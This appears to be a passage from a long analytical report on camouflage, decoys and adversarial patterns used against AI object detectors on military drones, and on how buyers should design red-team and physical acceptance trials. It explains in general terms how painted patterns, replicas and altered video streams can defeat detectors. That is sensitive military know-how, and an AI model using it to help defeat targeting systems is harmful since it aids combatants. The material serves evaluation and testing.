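Her words support a claim about computer vision models, but they are not evidence of what Russian commanders intended, which models anyone had tested or whether a weapon ever missed. Tyres could also defeat image matching but not object detection, or the reverse, because a seeker that matches images compares the view with a picture of one particular target, while an object detector looks for anything that resembles a class it learned in training.

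The black-and-white trucks appeared in late May 2026. Khomenko, in *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*, dates one report of a painted KamAZ to 30 May. Other pictures on social media showed KamAZ and Ural trucks in at least two patterns, zebra stripes and swirling, leaf-like shapes. The paint extended to the wheels and tyres.

At the time, Ukraine was attacking Russian supply traffic up to 200 km behind the front. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, reports that Ukraine used drones such as the US-made Hornet. After an operator selects a target, which AI may have flagged, the Hornet reportedly completes the attack by itself. The timing makes a link between the paint and these drones plausible. But RFE/RL relies on outside experts for its account of the paint's purpose, and neither it nor The War Zone cites a Russian order or statement.

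### Mannequins and dummy weapons

In November 2026, the Ukrainian news agency UNN described false firing positions along roads in occupied Ukraine in *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories*. Photographs show pickup trucks with uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns, imitating the mobile teams Russia uses against drones. UNN took the story from The Moscow Times, which cites Russian and Ukrainian monitoring channels. UNN thinks the mannequins are probably meant to fool drones with machine vision, and says there is no reliable data on whether they work. They might equally be meant to make a human pilot waste a drone or choose another road.

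A month later, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* described a dummy launcher that Ukraine's 42nd Brigade said it had found at a Russian position. According to the brigade, Russian troops place such dummies in plain view near real weapons, so Ukrainian drone operators searching for the source of incoming fire may find the dummy first and overlook the weapon. The brigade's spokesman also described a damaged tank disguised as the one that had fired, while the working tank was better hidden in a nearby shelter.

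The dummy launcher is better documented than the mannequins because the soldiers who found it filmed it. But the deception they describe was meant to fool people, so it is not evidence about object detectors. The soldiers also recognised the dummy, so their video shows a decoy that eventually failed.

Ukraine also builds decoys. Stars and Stripes (2026), a newspaper for US forces, reports that two American officers studied Ukrainian replicas of the Patriot air-defence system made of wood, metal and salvaged equipment. The officers say the replicas look real to reconnaissance drones overhead. This could mean that they look real to the drone's software, to the person watching its video, or to both.

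### How deception works without access to the detector

Unlike the designer of an adversarial patch, a crew painting stripes on a truck needs neither the detector nor a substitute for it. If the stripes work, it is probably because they make the truck look unlike the detector's training pictures. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that detectors learn to associate colours, patterns and textures with each class. Forest green and the letter Z would be obvious cues for Russian vehicles. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin describes the painted trucks as "out of distribution", the usual term for inputs that differ from the training data.

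De Cubber adds that a military detector has to be narrow, so that one trained on military buses does not report school buses. This narrowness protects civilians, but it may also make the detector easier to defeat with an unusual coat of paint.

A decoy works in the opposite way, by resembling a real target. A detector that labels a good replica "launcher" is working as trained. Unlike a patch optimised against one model, a convincing replica should deceive many models, and people too.

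A coarse painted pattern also stays visible from farther away than a finely detailed print. If each stripe is 30 cm wide, the pattern repeats every 60 cm. The 70-degree camera in the earlier example, which loses any detail that repeats more often than every 18 cm at 122 m, could still record these stripes at about 400 m. If the software shrank the frame to 640 pixels wide, the limit would be nearer 140 m. Beyond the limit, the stripes blur together and the truck appears plain grey in the detector's input.

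None of this shows that the paint works. The closest controlled evidence comes from tests that used random patterns as controls, because these trucks also have, roughly, an unoptimised pattern over the whole vehicle. In Phute and colleagues' simulator, random paint on a civilian car defeated the detector at night and in heavy rain but not at clear noon. Strange paint could have a larger effect on a detector trained on a narrow set of green military trucks.

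### Retraining and human observers

Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only for a short time. Engineers would need thousands of images of painted trucks to retrain the detector, and the painters could then change the pattern and start the cycle again. The trucks painted with swirls may be an early sign of this, or a different crew may have painted them. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation initiative, told RFE/RL that Ukraine is continuously adapting to new Russian camouflage but gave no details.

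Retraining a detector can almost completely undo the effect of a simple trick. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) trained a detector to find ten types of military vehicle in radar images. They then added the simulated echo of a corner reflector, a cheap metal object that shows up as a bright spot, to the centre of each vehicle. The detector's mAP fell from 57% to 32%, but recovered to 56% after they retrained it on vehicles with reflectors. They tested the retrained detector against the same trick in the same position, however, so the result does not show how well it would perform against a new one.

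Retraining also cannot begin until someone notices the problem. Zhang and colleagues estimate that updating software takes hours and training personnel takes weeks, while the time needed to discover an attack depends on luck and spot checks. When a decoy draws a strike, there is often footage of it that engineers can use for training. If the detector misses a truck, they have nothing to investigate unless a person or another sensor finds it. Vivid paint is a poor choice for avoiding discovery because people notice it easily.

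Engineers could even train a drone to look for the stripes once they have pictures of them. The War Zone points out that nothing else on the battlefield looks like the striped Russian trucks. In Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, the analyst Marijan warns that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern might make false detections, flagging a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building.

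The business magazine Fast Company (2026) considers the paint self-defeating because an operator watching the video will spot a black-and-white truck more easily than a green one and can attack it without help from AI. The paint also does not remove the heat of the engine. Fast Company goes too far, however, in calling a painted truck "thermally identical" to any other, because black paint warms more in sunlight than white.

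Whether the paint helps or harms the truck depends on how the operator and the detector divide the search. Suppose the detector finds an ordinary truck with probability 0.8 and the operator independently notices it with probability 0.2. At least one of them finds it with probability $1-0.2\times0.8=0.84$. If paint halves the detector's rate to 0.4 and raises the operator's to 0.5, the combined rate falls to 0.70. If it raises the operator's rate to 0.8, the combined rate rises to 0.88. An operator who supervises several drones may look only at objects the detector has flagged. In that case, the operator's better chance of noticing the truck hardly matters, and the paint halves the chance of finding it.

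### Why sightings do not yield a success rate

To measure the effect of the paint, an analyst would compare the share of plain trucks that drones attack with the share of painted ones:

$$\text{effect}=\frac{h_{\text{plain}}}{n_{\text{plain}}}-\frac{h_{\text{painted}}}{n_{\text{painted}}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of trucks that came within view of a drone using a detector, and $h$ is the number of these that a drone attacked. None of the four numbers is public. Photographs show that some painted trucks exist, but not how many there are or how often a drone flew over one.

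Even complete counts could mislead. A commander might paint the trucks that use the most dangerous roads, or send painted trucks out with better escorts. A fair comparison would then need plain trucks that travelled the same roads in the same weeks. Outsiders also do not know which detector a given drone carried, what its detection threshold was or whether the software was switched on. Pooling results from several drones and software versions would average detectors that the paint defeats with detectors it does not affect.

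Brave1's spokesperson says a human always authorises strikes. If so, a painted truck could survive because the detector missed it, the operator rejected it or no drone was free to attack it. A burnt-out one is equally ambiguous, since the operator may have found it without the detector.

Selective release of footage distorts the picture further. Let $p$ be the true share of encounters that end in a hit, $r_h$ the chance that anyone publishes footage of a hit, and $r_m$ the chance that anyone publishes footage of an encounter without one. The share of hits among published encounters is then

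$$\frac{p\,r_h}{p\,r_h+(1-p)\,r_m}.$$

If drones hit 20% of painted trucks, and their operators publish videos of half the hits but only 1% of the other encounters, 93% of the published videos will show a hit. Viewers would conclude that the paint was useless, although four trucks in five escaped. Russian channels could create the opposite impression by showing only trucks that came back.

### The dazzle-painted ships of the First World War

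Reporters call the truck paint "dazzle" after a much larger wartime experiment. In 1917, Britain began painting ships in bold, contrasting shapes so that submarine commanders would misjudge their course and speed. About 4,000 merchant ships and 400 naval vessels were painted this way, according to *John Graham Kerr and the Early Development of Ship Camouflage*. The paint was meant to make torpedoes miss, not to prevent recognition, so the results for ships would not carry over to trucks even if they were clear.

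They are not clear, although far better records exist for ships than for the trucks in Ukraine. Lovell, Sharman and Meese (2024), in *Dazzle camouflage*, give the number of Allied ships that the enemy sank, damaged or captured each year:

| Year | Ships | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1916 | 1,523 | – |
| 1917 | 3,725 | Submarine activity tripled; dazzle paint began; convoys began in mid-year |
| 1918 | 1,649 | Dazzle paint and convoys both in wide use |

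Comparing ship losses from year to year does not show what effect dazzle paint had. Losses more than doubled from 1916 to 1917, which Lovell and colleagues attribute to the submarines, and fell by more than half from 1917 to 1918, which they note historians traditionally credit to convoys.

The British Admiralty also analysed its shipping losses in 1918. *Dazzle Camouflage Affects Speed Perception*, a later experimental study, calls that analysis inconclusive because changes in paint coincided with differences in ship size and changes in military practice. If crews had painted mostly large ships, for example, and submarine commanders preferred large targets, painted ships would have suffered more attacks even if the paint helped.

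The Admiralty's report, which Wavell Room (2019) dates to July 1918, found "no definitive case on material grounds" for a benefit (quoted in Raven, *The Development of Naval Camouflage 1914*), but no proof of harm either. It suggested that the navy might continue the scheme, though on a smaller scale, because the paint was cheap and had raised crews' morale. The US Navy considered the paint's value beyond doubt. American accounts often repeated that only 1% of painted ships had been sunk, but *Blodgett's (1919) “Ship camouflage” 105 years on* (Meese and Strong, 2025) points out that this statistic came without a figure for unpainted ships.

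In 1919, Leo Blodgett, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had observers judge the direction of painted model ships through a periscope, and he reported errors of up to about 60°. Meese and Strong later reanalysed his data, added a new control experiment, and found that the paint had turned the apparent course by only about 7°. A larger error of 19° to 23°, which Blodgett had attributed to the paint, occurred even with plain ships because people tended to see a ship as sailing parallel to the horizon.

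Lovell and colleagues tested 16 people with a computer model of a ship and found a similar effect. A pattern of regular circles that they had designed shifted the ship's apparent course by about 10°. Depending on the ship's true direction, this error added to the observers' natural error or partly cancelled it. These experiments isolate the paint's effect on a person's judgement, which the wartime losses could not do, but they cannot show how many ships the paint saved.

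### Whether an optimised patch beats cheaper deception

Hartnett and colleagues set the standard that an optimised patch has to compete with ordinary camouflage and decoys. A net hides a truck from people as well as from software, requires no knowledge of the detector and stays useful when the enemy updates a model. Testing a patch against a random pattern does not settle this comparison, because the patch could beat a random sheet of the same size and still hide the truck less well than a net.

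Zhang and colleagues conclude that non-adversarial methods are often cheaper, more practical and more effective. Their visual evidence is the desert trial, in which the printed patches at best split the box around the Jeep in two, at a height of about 100 feet. Their only direct comparison of optimised and crude methods concerns sound. They altered recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers and measured how often a model still recognised who was speaking:

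| Change to the recording | Speaker recognised |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Optimised noise | 70% |
| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Two of the three crude changes did more damage than the optimised noise. But Zhang and colleagues had computed that noise to fool a different type of model, one that transcribes speech, against which they could make it succeed every time. The comparison was therefore not a best case for the attacker, although they call it one. It does show that a crude method can beat a sophisticated one aimed at the wrong model. An army that has not captured the enemy's detector would probably face that situation. The comparison provides little evidence on whether stripes or nets would work better than a patch on a truck.

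The same RAND report leaves decoys to future work. The Czech field trial included decoy mortars, but only human observers looked for them. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes the effect of decoys on automated classifiers as the author's proposal, "not an observed result". Maurin served at a command post in Ukraine and now runs a company that makes decoys.

Maurin would judge a decoy by whether the enemy spends more on attacking it than it cost, and by whether it gives friendly forces more freedom to act. In his clearest example, which involves radar rather than cameras, Russia sends unarmed foam and wooden drones along with its armed ones. A lens on each decoy gives it a radar echo similar to an armed drone's. The decoys cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars.

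Better detectors may make crude decoys worthless. Saab, which sells camouflage, predicts in *Why camouflage designers can't ignore AI* that AI will quickly learn to distinguish poor decoys from real equipment, while decoys designed around the features detectors use could become more valuable. Alexander Schwegmann of Germany's Fraunhofer institute, whom Saab interviewed, expects adversarial patterns to supplement rather than replace classical camouflage because their effects are still fragile outdoors.

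A simple model shows how much depends on the quality of the copy. Suppose that an attacker with one weapon sees a real launcher and $m$ replicas, and is $q$ times as likely to choose any given replica as the real launcher. The chance that he chooses the real one is

$$P(\text{real})=\frac{1}{1+mq}.$$

Three perfect replicas ($q=1$) reduce that chance from 100% to 25%. If the detector usually recognises them as false and $q$ falls to 0.2, they still reduce it to 62.5%. A tester could estimate $q$ for a particular system by filming the launcher and its replicas from the same positions and recording which one the detector and the operator choose.

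## Which results should count at acceptance

Suppose an army is considering buying a drone. Its detector loses most of its accuracy when a red team pastes patterns into stored images. The red team then prints its best pattern, fixes it to a truck and flies the drone over the truck 22 times, and the drone detects the truck every time. People who accept both results can still disagree about whether to buy the drone. Some would count only the flights, while others would count the results from the pasted patterns because a future enemy may make better prints. A third group would use the results from the pasted patterns to decide where to fly next.

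### Counting only physical results

Those who count only physical results argue that digital attacks assume access that a truck's crew does not have. The crew does lack that access when the detector is in a sealed munition with no data link. Counting only physical results would also have prevented some false alarms, since RAND's patches sharply lowered detectors' scores in image files but had no effect in the desert.

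Most digital tests paste a pattern into an image only as a substitute for printing it, so the right objection to them is that the substitute may be inaccurate. But where an intruder can reach the video stream, altering the pixels is the attack itself, and printed patterns cannot test the defence against it. A rule that counted only physical results would leave any weakness to this attack out of the acceptance decision.

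The rule also counts every failed print as evidence of a strong detector, although the red team may have made a poor print. RAND's patches appeared in the film at less than a tenth of the pixel width they were designed for. If such failures counted in a system's favour, a manufacturer that chose its own red team would have an incentive to hire a bad one.

Prints also improve, as they did on the iPhone, where AdvPatch failed and the later patch by Wei and colleagues worked.

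### Counting digital worst cases

The opposite rule would judge a system by the worst result that anyone can produce in image files. A red team can paste dozens of patterns onto thousands of images in the time it takes to arrange a flight. The team can also assume full knowledge of the detector, which an enemy may gain years later by capturing a drone. Military equipment stays in service for a long time, so supporters of this rule want it to withstand better attacks than today's.

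Detectors in published tests rarely withstand an attacker who knows them and can change every pixel. In van Lier and colleagues' test, a faint overlay cut the detector's accuracy by 90% at the median distance. A test that every candidate fails does not help a buyer choose between them, and a buyer who rejects them all may be left with an older system that finds fewer trucks, whether or not the trucks carry adversarial patterns.

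The result also depends on how much the tester lets the attack change the pixels. The same overlay hid hardly any vehicles at one limit and many at a slightly higher one. Neither limit corresponds to anything a crew can do with paint, so the buyer has no physical reason to prefer either.

### Whether a digital score bounds the physical one

The digital rule would be easier to defend if a digital score were an upper bound on physical success. A buyer could then clear any system with a low digital score without flying it. Let $m(a)$ be the miss rate under attack $a$, $A_p$ the set of changes that an opponent can make to the scene, as they appear in the image, and $A_d$ the set of changes that the digital test allows. If $A_d$ includes everything in $A_p$, then

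$$\max_{a\in A_p} m(a)\;\le\;\max_{a\in A_d} m(a).$$

But testers never measure the right-hand side. They measure the miss rate under $\hat a$, the best attack that their optimiser found, and all they know is that

$$m(\hat a)\;\le\;\max_{a\in A_d} m(a).$$

The best physical attack and the measured digital score both lie below the same unknown maximum, so either can be higher. In practice, $A_d$ is also too small. For example, a test with a patch pasted on the roof does not include a fully painted truck, a sheet that reflects the sun or a shadow across the bonnet.

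Published results confirm that printed attacks can work better than their digital tests suggested. In Du and colleagues' street tests, the roof patch lowered scores more outdoors than in the image files in five of six combinations of car, light and movement, though in two of those five the difference was very small. Xie and colleagues' umbrella was also more effective against commercial drones than its digital score suggested.

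A digital score estimates the physical one with an error of unknown size and direction, so a buyer also cannot apply a standard correction factor. For Lou and colleagues' camouflages, dividing the effect on the scale model by the effect in the simulator gives 1.02 for ACTIVE, 0.72 for R-PGA, 0.49 for GCAC and 0.26 for DTA. A factor that fits one pattern can therefore be wrong by a factor of about four for another. The ranking can also change, as it did outdoors when roof patches beat ground strips.

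### Digital tests choose the conditions, physical trials decide

Under the remaining rule, the army uses image files and simulators to find the ranges, angles and weather in which an attack seems most likely to work, then flies the aircraft in those conditions. Flagging a harmless condition only wastes some flights, but rating a harmful one as safe is dangerous because nobody then flies in it.

This is the best of the three rules, but it needs two additions. Testers have to fly some passes in conditions that are safe according to the simulator. They also have to accept a digital result as decisive when the threat is digital, as with van Lier and colleagues' overlay. A successful attack on the real video link, with the access that the requirement assumes, then counts as much as a successful flight.

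### Matching the evidence to the decision

An acceptance decision usually follows several smaller ones, which need different evidence:

| Decision | Evidence that is good enough | What would mislead the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a weakness to investigate? | Any digital, simulated or scale-model attack that clearly beats a random pattern | Treating a low attack score as proof of safety |
| Which of two detectors is harder to attack? | Image insertion on the same targets, with new patterns optimised against each detector; flights if the result is close | Patterns optimised against only one of them |
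| Has retraining weakened the detector? | A replay of film from earlier physical trials, plus new patterns pasted into images | Testing only the old patterns |
| How often will the system fail in service? | Physical trials in conditions drawn at random and weighted by how often they occur | Trials only in the worst conditions |
| Should the buyer reject the system? | A physical success within the required conditions that the testers can repeat | A single missed frame, or a digital score for a physical threat |

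Testers can compare two detectors more precisely by looking at the targets on which the detectors disagree. Suppose detectors A and B are tested on the same 200 trucks. Both find 150, only A finds 24, only B finds 10 and neither finds the other 16, so A finds 87% of the trucks and B finds 80%. If the detectors were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 10 would occur by chance less than 3% of the time. An analyst who treated the results as coming from different sets of trucks would put that chance at about 6% and might dismiss a real difference.

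The raw film from every physical trial is worth keeping because engineers can run a retrained detector on it overnight and find out whether the old prints now work better, without another flight. The red team should also paste new patterns optimised against the retrained detector into the film. If these do much better than the old ones did, the buyer needs new flights.

A trial in the worst conditions gives a poor estimate of the failure rate in service. Suppose the system misses patterned trucks 40% of the time in conditions that make up 5% of encounters, and 2% of the time otherwise. The overall miss rate is $0.05\times0.40+0.95\times0.02=3.9\%$, but a trial confined to the bad conditions would give 40%. A commander needs the 40% figure to decide when to use the drone, while a planner deciding how many to buy needs the overall rate.

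### Why one success outweighs many failures

An enemy needs only one pattern that defeats the detector, which he can then copy onto every truck. A red team has found such a pattern if it shows that a print hides a truck within the required conditions. Failed attempts rule out only the prints the team tested, which it made with its own skill and equipment.

Suppose that the buyer thinks it as likely as not that some printable pattern would defeat the system, and that the red team would find one in 30% of cases where it exists. If the red team fails, the probability of a weakness falls from 50% to

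$$\frac{0.5\times0.7}{0.5\times0.7+0.5\times1}=41\%.$$

If the red team succeeds, and only 1% of sound detectors would produce a false success, the probability that the detector has a weakness rises to 97%. A failed attack is stronger evidence that the detector is sound when the red team is skilled. If the team would find an existing weakness 90% of the time, its failure lowers the probability of a weakness to 9%. A buyer can check a red team's skill by first giving it a detector with a known weakness.

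The success has to be repeatable because a detector sometimes misses a truck for ordinary reasons. If it misses clean trucks in 10% of passes, it will miss a given truck on three passes out of three 0.1% of the time. A red team that tries 100 prints that have no effect, with three passes each, therefore has a 9.5% chance of seeing at least one such streak. The testers should use the first flights to pick the best print and count only new flights with that print.

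Few repetitions are then enough. If the system misses the patterned truck in five independent passes out of five, the true miss rate $p$ in those conditions is, with 95% confidence, at least

$$p=0.05^{1/5}=55\%.$$

If the contract requires detection in at least 80% of passes under those conditions, the system has failed. Proving a low miss rate takes far more flights.

A successful attack counts only if it falls within the terms of the requirement. A patch that hides a truck at 10 km does not matter if the contract demands detection only up to 3 km. An attack in which the red team used the detector's parameters counts if the requirement assumes that an enemy may capture a drone. The contract should set these terms before the trial, because afterwards the manufacturer has an incentive to call a successful attack unrealistic.

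As an alternative to rejection, the manufacturer may retrain the detector or add a thermal camera, or the army may restrict the drone to conditions in which the attack fails. Any of these changes needs a new trial with new patterns.

### What a usable physical trial needs

A trial of a hiding attack needs four versions of the same vehicle, which testers call arms:

| Arm | What it shows |
|---|---|
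| Normal paint, no pattern | Whether the system finds the vehicle at all in these conditions |
| Random pattern of the same size, material and position | How much of the effect comes from covering part of the vehicle |
| Ordinary camouflage, such as a net | Whether the optimised pattern adds anything to what armies already have |
| Optimised pattern | Whether the attack works |

For an attack meant to cause false detections, the camouflage arm should be an ordinary decoy, and the clean arm should be the same patch of ground left empty.

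The testers have to use the system as the army will use it, with its own camera, compression, resizing and detection threshold. They should save the raw frames and all scores, including those below the threshold. If an operator is part of the system, he should not know where the vehicle is or which arm of the test he is looking at.

Testers also have to measure the conditions. They should record fog as visibility in kilometres, long range as a distance with a stated lens setting, and angle as the camera's elevation above the horizon as seen from the vehicle. They should also log the side from which the drone approached.

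Before each day's flights, the testers should check at close range that the print works. They bring the camera near enough for the print to span as many pixels as it did in the images used to design it. For a 1.2 m print designed at 160 pixels, and the 70-degree camera with 1920-pixel video from the earlier examples, that distance is

$$R=\frac{1920\times1.2}{2\times160\times\tan 35^\circ}\approx 10\text{ m}.$$

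The optimised print should lower the detector's score there clearly more than the random print does. If it does not, something went wrong in the printing or the design, and the print's failure at long range would be no evidence that the system is robust. The testers should repeat the check at the end of the day, because dust and sun may have changed the print.

Each separate deployment counts as one result, however many frames it produces. Before each deployment, the crew refits the pattern and moves the vehicle. As often as possible, they also use a different vehicle or wait for another day. The plan should define success beforehand, for example as the system failing to report the truck before the drone comes within 1 km.

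Testing several patterns is better than testing one, because twenty-nine deployments of a single print provide evidence only about that print. If the red team makes ten prints independently and the testers draw one at random for each deployment, the result applies to the kind of print this red team can make.

### What the trial costs

Three ranges, four angles and three kinds of weather make $3\times4\times3=36$ combinations, or cells. By the formula already applied to RAND's flights, ruling out a 10% success rate at 95% confidence takes 29 deployments per cell with no successes. All 36 cells would take 1,044 deployments, or 105 flying days for a crew that manages ten a day. If a simulator narrows the choice to six cells, the same crew would need 174 deployments over 18 days.

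Waiting for fog lengthens the full trial further. Twelve of the 36 cells need fog, which means 348 deployments, or 35 foggy days. If one day in ten is foggy, the team will need about a year to get that many.

These figures cover only the optimised arm. If the crew films each of the four arms in a separate pass, the totals rise to 4,176 and 696 flights. If the army supplies four trucks of the same type, the crew can park them well apart and film them all in one pass. This keeps the totals at 1,044 and 174, provided the crew swaps the trucks' positions at random, and is much cheaper than flying four times as often.

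Twenty-nine deployments per cell also give 95% confidence only for each cell separately. If the true success rate were 10% in every cell, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one of the 36 cells would be 82%. To keep that chance below 5%, the testers would need 63 deployments per cell, or 2,268 in all. With six cells, they would need 46 per cell, or 276 in all.

A rule that allows no misses is hard on good systems too. Suppose that the pattern has no effect at all and the drone misses 2% of trucks for ordinary reasons. It will get through 29 deployments without a miss only 56% of the time. Allowing a miss or two, and flying more to compensate, treats such a system more fairly while still excluding a 10% rate in each cell at 95% confidence:

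| Misses allowed per cell | Deployments per cell | Total for six cells | Chance that the 2% system passes one cell | Chance that it passes all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 174 | 56% | 3% |
| 1 | 46 | 276 | 77% | 20% |
| 2 | 61 | 366 | 88% | 45% |

The buyer has to choose the row before the trial. Testers who plan for 29 deployments, see one miss and then extend the trial to 46 give a bad system an extra chance to pass. A buyer who can afford only 174 deployments should either expect to fail many sound systems under a strict rule or accept a weaker claim, such as an attack success rate below 20%, which takes 14 deployments per cell if the system misses nothing.

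### The risk of flying in the wrong six cells

Reducing the deployments from 1,044 to 174 relies on the simulator to choose which six of the 36 cells to test. If an attack works in only one cell and the simulator is no better than chance, the six chosen cells will include that cell one time in six. Simulators can differ widely on which cells to choose, as they did on whether the FCA camouflage works at night.

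The obvious safeguard is to add a few cells chosen at random from the other 30. Adding three, with 29 deployments each, takes 87 more deployments. If the simulator missed ten bad cells among those 30, there is a 72% chance that the three include at least one of them, but the chance drops to 10% if it missed only one.

Spreading a similar number of flights thinly across the other 30 cells works better. Three deployments in each make 90 in total. If an attack succeeds half the time in one overlooked cell, the testers have an 87.5% chance of seeing at least one success there, and can then run the full set of flights in that cell. Ordinary misses will cause some false alarms, about two in 90 deployments for a system that misses 2% of trucks, but a few repeat flights will rule out most of them.

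If no attack succeeds in any of the 90 deployments, the average success rate over those 30 cells is below 3.3% at 95% confidence. A single cell could still have a high success rate, since three deployments are too few to estimate one cell's rate well. The combined plan takes 264 deployments, a quarter of the full matrix, and has a good chance of revealing the simulator's worst mistakes.

### What the US rules require

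The US rules call for adversarial testing but don't specify whether it must be physical. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Operational tests assess whether a system is effective and suitable for its users, and live-fire tests assess whether it survives attack and how lethal it is. The manual focuses on supervised learning, the usual way to train an object detector, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning.

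Live-fire tests must include "counter-AI techniques" and evasion, which the department defines as a deliberate attempt to manipulate or deceive an AI system. This definition covers both a pattern on a truck's roof and an altered video stream. Tests of the AI model itself "may include" its performance under adversarial attack, but don't have to. None of the procedures specifies whether testers must print a pattern or may paste it into images. The independent test data, which testers withhold from the developer, may be real, synthetic or both, but the test plan must define which are which.

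Elsewhere in the same manual, the Department of Defense requires testers to evaluate the model together with the rest of the system and its operators, so a frame-by-frame score alone is not enough, however they obtained it. The department also wants testers to seek contract terms that give access to the trained parameters. A government red team could use those parameters to make white-box patterns, whereas the red team in DARPA's SABER programme gets no parameters in advance.

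The Department of Defense's companion manual on simulation, *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024), applies to any physical, mathematical or digital representation that supplies official results "in lieu of required live data". On a natural reading, this includes a 1:24 model car and a pasted patch as well as a simulator. A red team may use any of these freely to look for weaknesses. But before their results can replace flights that the test plan requires, the test organisation has to accredit them, which means approving them for that particular use.

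The test organisation may not accredit a simulation until someone has validated it for the relevant region of the operating envelope, with data that were not used to build or fit it. A simulator compared only with flights at 60 m in sunshine is therefore not ready to replace flights at 400 m in fog. A lack of live data for some conditions "may prevent" accreditation for those conditions.

The department allows testers to extrapolate from physical laws if they understand the limits and quantify the uncertainty. Testers could extrapolate the number of pixels on a target or the loss of contrast in haze, which follow known formulas. Extrapolating the detector's response to those pixels would be much harder to justify, because that response follows no such law.

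The simulation manual also lists acceptable reasons to simulate, including the absence of real threats and limits on scale or safety. Testers can print an adversarial pattern for the price of a poster, so they could hardly claim that the threat is unavailable. They would have to justify simulation by the number of flights that real tests would need. The Department of Defense asks for a statistical calculation in advance, such as a power analysis, but it sets no fixed sample size or maximum error and leaves the acceptable uncertainty to each accreditation plan. Two programmes could therefore accept the same simulator on very different evidence.

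Both manuals took effect on 9 December 2024. The Department of Defense now calls itself the Department of War. In July 2026, its *DoW Manuals & Publications* still listed both manuals without changes, and in September 2026, its *DoW Issuances* listed their parent instruction, *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), without changes.

Guidebooks rank below these documents. Slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, explain that instructions and manuals set out what the department requires, while guidebooks give practitioners detail on how to do it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers tests during development, when a manufacturer can still fix a weakness cheaply. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* of DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, has entries up to April 2026 and lists no replacement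 for it. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for T&E Guidebook* (2025) gives similar help with simulation. Neither guidebook gives a programme a binding rule on printed patterns.

Attacks through the video link may fall partly under other rules, since the Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026) deals separately with cyber tests during development. A buyer should make sure one of the two test teams is responsible for altered video, because each could assume the other has covered it.

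Pressure to use more simulation in testing is also growing. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, wants test policy to require repeated rounds of testing that include digital twins, detailed computer models of a particular system. The Defense Department fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations on testing.

An individual programme can close the gap itself by specifying in its test strategy that evasion tests of a camera system must include printed patterns on real vehicles, at specified ranges and angles, with a fixed number of separate deployments. It can also require the manufacturer, by contract, to hand over the trained parameters early enough for the red team to make the prints.
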